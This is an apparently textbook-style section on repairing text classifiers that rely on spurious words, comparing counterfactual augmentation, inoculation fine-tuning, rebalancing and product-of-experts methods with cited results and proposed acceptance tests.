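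## Repairing the classifier and judging the repair

Once tests have confirmed that a classifier relies on a word it should ignore, its developers can change the training data and retrain it. They can add copies of training texts with a replacement rule applied, add texts edited so that their label changes, rebalance or reweight the existing texts, or collect new ones. The right choice depends on the fault. Rebalancing can't help, for example, if "colour" never appears in the training texts.

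| Confirmed fault | Suitable repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier treats interchangeable words differently, such as "film" and "movie" | Copies with the words exchanged and the label kept | It learns only those words |
| A word or form is missing from the data, such as "colour" or "which" | The same kind of copies, or new texts that contain it | The copies sound artificial |
| A pattern without a synonym occurs mostly with one label, such as negation | Rebalancing or reweighting | Too few counterexamples |
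| The classifier ignores the words that determine the label | Edits that change the label | The editors have habits of their own |
| The instructions to annotators caused the skew | New texts, collected differently | Cost, and new artefacts |

New texts help only if the collection procedure changes, because more texts written to the same instructions would reproduce the skew.

### A small trial first

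Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a cheap trial that helps to tell a gap in the data from a weakness of the model. They take a trained model and train it a little further on a few examples of the kind it gets wrong. Then they measure its accuracy on other examples of that kind and on the ordinary test set. There are three typical outcomes:

1. The model now does well on both. The original data probably lacked such examples.
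2. Neither accuracy changes. The model probably can't learn what the examples require.
3. Ordinary accuracy falls. The new examples conflict with the original data in some way, for instance because one of the two sets contains artefacts.

They tried this on two older inference networks trained on MNLI. One set of difficult examples added "and true is true" to each hypothesis to change the word overlap, and another added "and false is not true" to introduce a negation. For one of the networks, 100 examples were enough to close more than 90% of the gap on each set, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Misspelled words gave the second outcome, because neither network improved much.

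The third result came from a set of number problems. Both networks closed the whole gap, one of them with only 100 examples, but their ordinary accuracy fell substantially. They had hardly learned arithmetic from so few examples. They could succeed by learning a new shortcut, because 35% of the hypotheses in the set contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral.

The successes with negation are doubtful for a similar reason. A network can learn to ignore the fixed phrase "and false is not true" and still treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. The trial shows that the network can learn to handle such examples, but not that it has stopped using negation as a shortcut.

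The third outcome also occurs with newer models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the trial to RoBERTa on an inference task whose premises are tables. Training on 100 to 300 edited examples raised accuracy on difficult edited tests but lowered it on the original test sets.

For the rule film → movie, the trial could use copies of 100 training reviews with the word replaced, half of them positive and half negative, because a model trained on mostly positive examples may learn to answer "positive" regardless of the text. If the rule still flips as many predictions afterwards, a larger set of copies is unlikely to help, and it makes sense to look again at causes such as tokenisation.

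### Copies with the words exchanged

Adding copies with the words swapped also changes the label counts. Suppose "film" occurs in 300 training reviews, 168 of them positive (56%), and "movie" in 300 others, 135 of them positive (45%). If the developers copy the "film" reviews and replace "film" with "movie", then "movie" occurs in 600 reviews, 303 of them positive (50.5%), while "film" stays at 56%. If they also copy the original "movie" reviews with "film" in place of "movie", both words end up at 50.5%. Copying in only one direction therefore removes only half of the gap between the two words, even if all the flips ran in that direction.

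Ribeiro and colleagues repaired their models by applying the vetted rules to the training data and retraining on the original and altered texts together. To test the repair, they applied the same rules to validation texts that the model had labelled correctly. A model without the fault would also label the altered versions correctly.

| | Errors on rule-changed texts | Errors on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
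| Photograph questions, before | 12.6% | 44.4% |
| Photograph questions, after | 1.4% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews, before | 12.6% | 22.1% |
| Film reviews, after | 3.4% | 21.3% |

The changes in ordinary error are no larger than those from retraining with a different random start. For the review classifier, the repair also worked on IMDB test sentences, even though the training data came from Rotten Tomatoes.

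But the training and the test used the same rules, so the result shows that the models learned those rules. That is nearly enough for color → colour, where the model had to learn that the two spellings mean the same thing. It is weaker evidence for movie → film, because the classifier may now treat these two words alike and still rely on other words that reviewers happened to use more often in praise.

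In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (December 2024), Verma and Agarwal tried a similar repair with inserted words. They trained ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and put trigger words such as "nobody" and "cats" in front of the hypotheses. Then they trained the model for one more pass on 6,000 training pairs, half of which contained a trigger.

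| Correct label | Ordinary pairs, before | Random words, before | Triggers, before | Ordinary pairs, after | Triggers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 91.2% | 92.0% |

By the standard of the small trial, this is the first outcome, and Verma and Agarwal conclude that the model unlearned the spurious correlations. That conclusion is less secure because they didn't test random words again after the repair, although these had caused a 19-point drop on entailment pairs. It's therefore unclear whether the model became less sensitive to stray words in general.

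The other problem is that the repaired model did slightly better with triggers than without them on all three labels. The differences are small and may be chance. But the test triggers depended on the correct label, with "nobody" in front of entailment pairs and "cats" in front of neutral ones. If the extra training pairs followed the same scheme, the model could have learned that an opening "nobody" means entailment, a new shortcut in the opposite direction. The paper describes the triggers in the training pairs as uniformly distributed. This may mean that each trigger appeared equally often with every label, which would rule out the new shortcut. Testing the repaired model on contradiction pairs with "nobody" in front would show whether it learned the shortcut.

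Xu and colleagues defend the classifier by replacing one word in many of the training texts and keeping the label, without fixing a list of rules in advance. Some of the new words are random. The program uses gradients to pick others that should do the most damage, and a third group consists of words at least 2.7 times as frequent under some other label. The table shows how often their single-word attack succeeded before and after the defence.

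| | BERT, before | BERT, random replacements only | BERT, full defence | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 66.2% | 33.7% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 84.2% | 61.8% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1% | 77.9% | 68.8% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 64.4% | 94.2% | 68.4% |

The attack's success rate fell by an average of 30.4 points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. This test is harder than the SEARs test because the attack can search for new words that fool the repaired classifier. But most attacks on reviews and hate speech still succeeded. Random replacements alone also produced part of the improvement, so some of the gain comes from general robustness rather than from removing particular associations.

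The defence also worked much better on texts the classifier had trained on. For BERT on MR, single-word robustness rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts.

The third kind of replacement has a more basic drawback as a fix for dataset bias. In film reviews, the words that are much more frequent under the negative label must include many like "terrible". Putting "terrible" into a positive review and keeping the label teaches the classifier to give less weight to a word it should use to judge sentiment.

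### Rebalancing and reweighting

The patterns that UNMASK confirms by editing them out of texts can also define groups for rebalancing. For each pattern and label, a program splits the texts by whether they contain the pattern and draws equally many from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several ways of using these groups. One retrains only the classifier's final layer on the balanced texts. Another, a *product of experts*, first trains a small model on the patterns alone. It then trains the main model jointly with the small one, so the main model gains little from learning what the patterns already predict. A weighted version also gives more influence to rare combinations of pattern and label.

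They measured the result on HANS, the test set for word overlap, and on CivilComments, where they used *worst-group accuracy*. This is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, each of which combines an identity, such as Muslim or female, with a label, toxic or not toxic.

| Repair | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Worst group, BERT | Worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
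| Final layer only | no gain | no gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |

The weighted product of experts raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.58 points and lowered scores on ordinary MNLI pairs by at most 1.2 points. Retraining the final layer helped less on HANS but did better on CivilComments, where it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, so the automatic patterns seem to be an adequate substitute for hand labelling.

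To explain the reversal, Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the final layer can only reweight features the rest of the network has already computed. They think word overlap is spread too widely across the three inference labels for reweighting to work. A method that works on one task still has to be tested on others. For example, erasing the pattern directions from BERT's representations raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 65.4% but led to a drop of about 15 points on MNLI.

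A gain in fairness can also hide a shift from one kind of error to another. With the unweighted product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy on harmless comments than a plain list of the ten words with the highest PMI, but lower accuracy on toxic comments, for all eight identities. The classifier relied less on identity words as a sign of toxicity, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse aimed at the same groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the plain word list.

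### Edits that change the label

While copies with exchanged words teach a classifier what to ignore, rewrites that reverse the correct label are meant to teach it what to attend to. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to write such versions, changing only what was necessary. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest", and the rating changed from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

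Every word the worker leaves unchanged then occurs once with each label. "Romantic" had predicted praise and "horror" criticism, but because workers never edited them, neither predicted the label in the combined data. The method can therefore neutralise spurious words that nobody has identified. But it is slow, taking about five minutes per review and about four per inference sentence. The whole study, which covered 2,500 reviews and 2,500 sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

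For each type of data, the next table compares BERT models trained on the same number of examples (3,400 reviews or 8,300 sentence pairs). "With edits" means that half the reviews, or about four fifths of the pairs, were edited.

| Test texts | Original texts only | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, original | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| IMDB reviews, edited | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
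| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| SNLI pairs, original | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| SNLI pairs, edited premise | 44.6% | 64.6% |
| SNLI pairs, edited hypothesis | 66.1% | 69.6% |

The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are the best evidence, because those texts come from other sources and nobody edited them. The gains on edited texts may partly reflect the editors' style. On the SNLI pairs with an edited hypothesis, training on more original data worked even better, with BERT reaching 74.3% after training on all 500,000 original pairs.

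Later results for inference were disappointing. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) traces this to the same mechanism that makes the method work. For example, a worker given the premise "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" turns entailment into contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The word "two" now occurs once with each label, as a spurious word would, even though changing it to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. If most workers change verbs, the classifier learns to rely on verbs and neglect numbers. Joshi and He use a simplified mathematical model to show that editing too few of the relevant features can produce a worse classifier than making no edits.

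Their experiments support this. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. After training on edits that only insert words, it scored 79.3% on new edits of that type but 55.0% on edits that change a negation. When trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs instead, it scored 69.3% on the negation edits. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they mixed in more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400.

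This also helps to explain why the benefit shrinks as data grows. Ordinary pairs keep adding variety, while further edits repeat the same few kinds of change. On MNLI, a model trained on edited SNLI data did better than one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Better pretraining also removed the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary pairs.

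Worse, the editors introduced artefacts of their own. Contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't", and the edits increased this skew. On MNLI pairs that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Anyone who adds edited texts should therefore count labels again before retraining.

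Programs can write more varied edits at lower cost. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) doesn't require minimal changes and uses a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. Classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than classifiers trained on the crowdsourced edits of Kaushik and colleagues in most tests on text from other sources, but worse at classifying edits written by people.

More recent work aims such edits at particular artefacts. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first finds short phrases that predict a label in SNLI. Language models then make small changes to the premise that change the label but keep the phrase, and several other models check the result. Training keeps the mix of original and edited pairs balanced so that the classifier retains what it learned earlier. This method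 directly targets a skew that label counts have confirmed. It aims to split each phrase about evenly between two conflicting labels, so in a task with three labels, the phrase would still be evidence against the third unless other edits cover it. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, the evaluation used SNLI and the small ELECTRA model, so it provides little evidence about other sources or larger models.

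### Acceptance tests

There is no standard test for whether a repair has worked. The steps below are based on the weaknesses of these studies, and the numbers in the steps are recommendations.

1. **Hold out rules.** Before retraining, set aside about a third of the vetted rules, including some that share a word with the training rules. If film → movie goes into the training, film → picture can stay out. Then run the original search again on the repaired classifier, because the repair may have created new weaknesses.
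2. **Use another source.** Test on texts from a different site or a different group of annotators. An ordinary test set shares the old bias, so a successful repair can even lower the score on it.
3. **Train several times.** Repeat the training with at least five random starts, with and without the repair. The weighted product of experts averaged 65.0% on HANS with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs, and the unweighted version averaged 63.8%, so three runs can't show which is better.
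4. **Check the words that should matter.** Exchange "good" for "bad", or add a negation that changes the correct label, and confirm that the prediction still changes. For toxicity, report missed abuse and false alarms separately for each group.
5. **Keep the final test separate.** Developers who try seven repairs and report the best one need fresh texts to measure it on.

The fourth test checks for a repair that reduces flips by making the classifier insensitive. For example, a classifier that gave every review the same label would pass every test for flips.

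In this invented example, a repair passes the obvious test but fails the others. The developers add copies that replace "film" with "movie", but never the reverse, and copies made with loose adjective rules such as good → decent. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| film → movie, mean change in log-odds of positive | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| film → picture (held out), mean change in log-odds of positive | −0.25 | −0.22 |
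| Accuracy on reviews from another site | 84% | 84% |
| Predictions that change when "good" becomes "bad" in short positive reviews | 81% | 62% |

The trained rule has almost stopped working, but the held-out rule works nearly as well as before. This fits the label counts, since copies in one direction leave "film" at 56% positive. The last row shows a more serious problem, because training with the adjective rules has made the classifier almost insensitive to the strength of an opinion. The developers should add the copies for movie → film, drop the adjective rules and train again.
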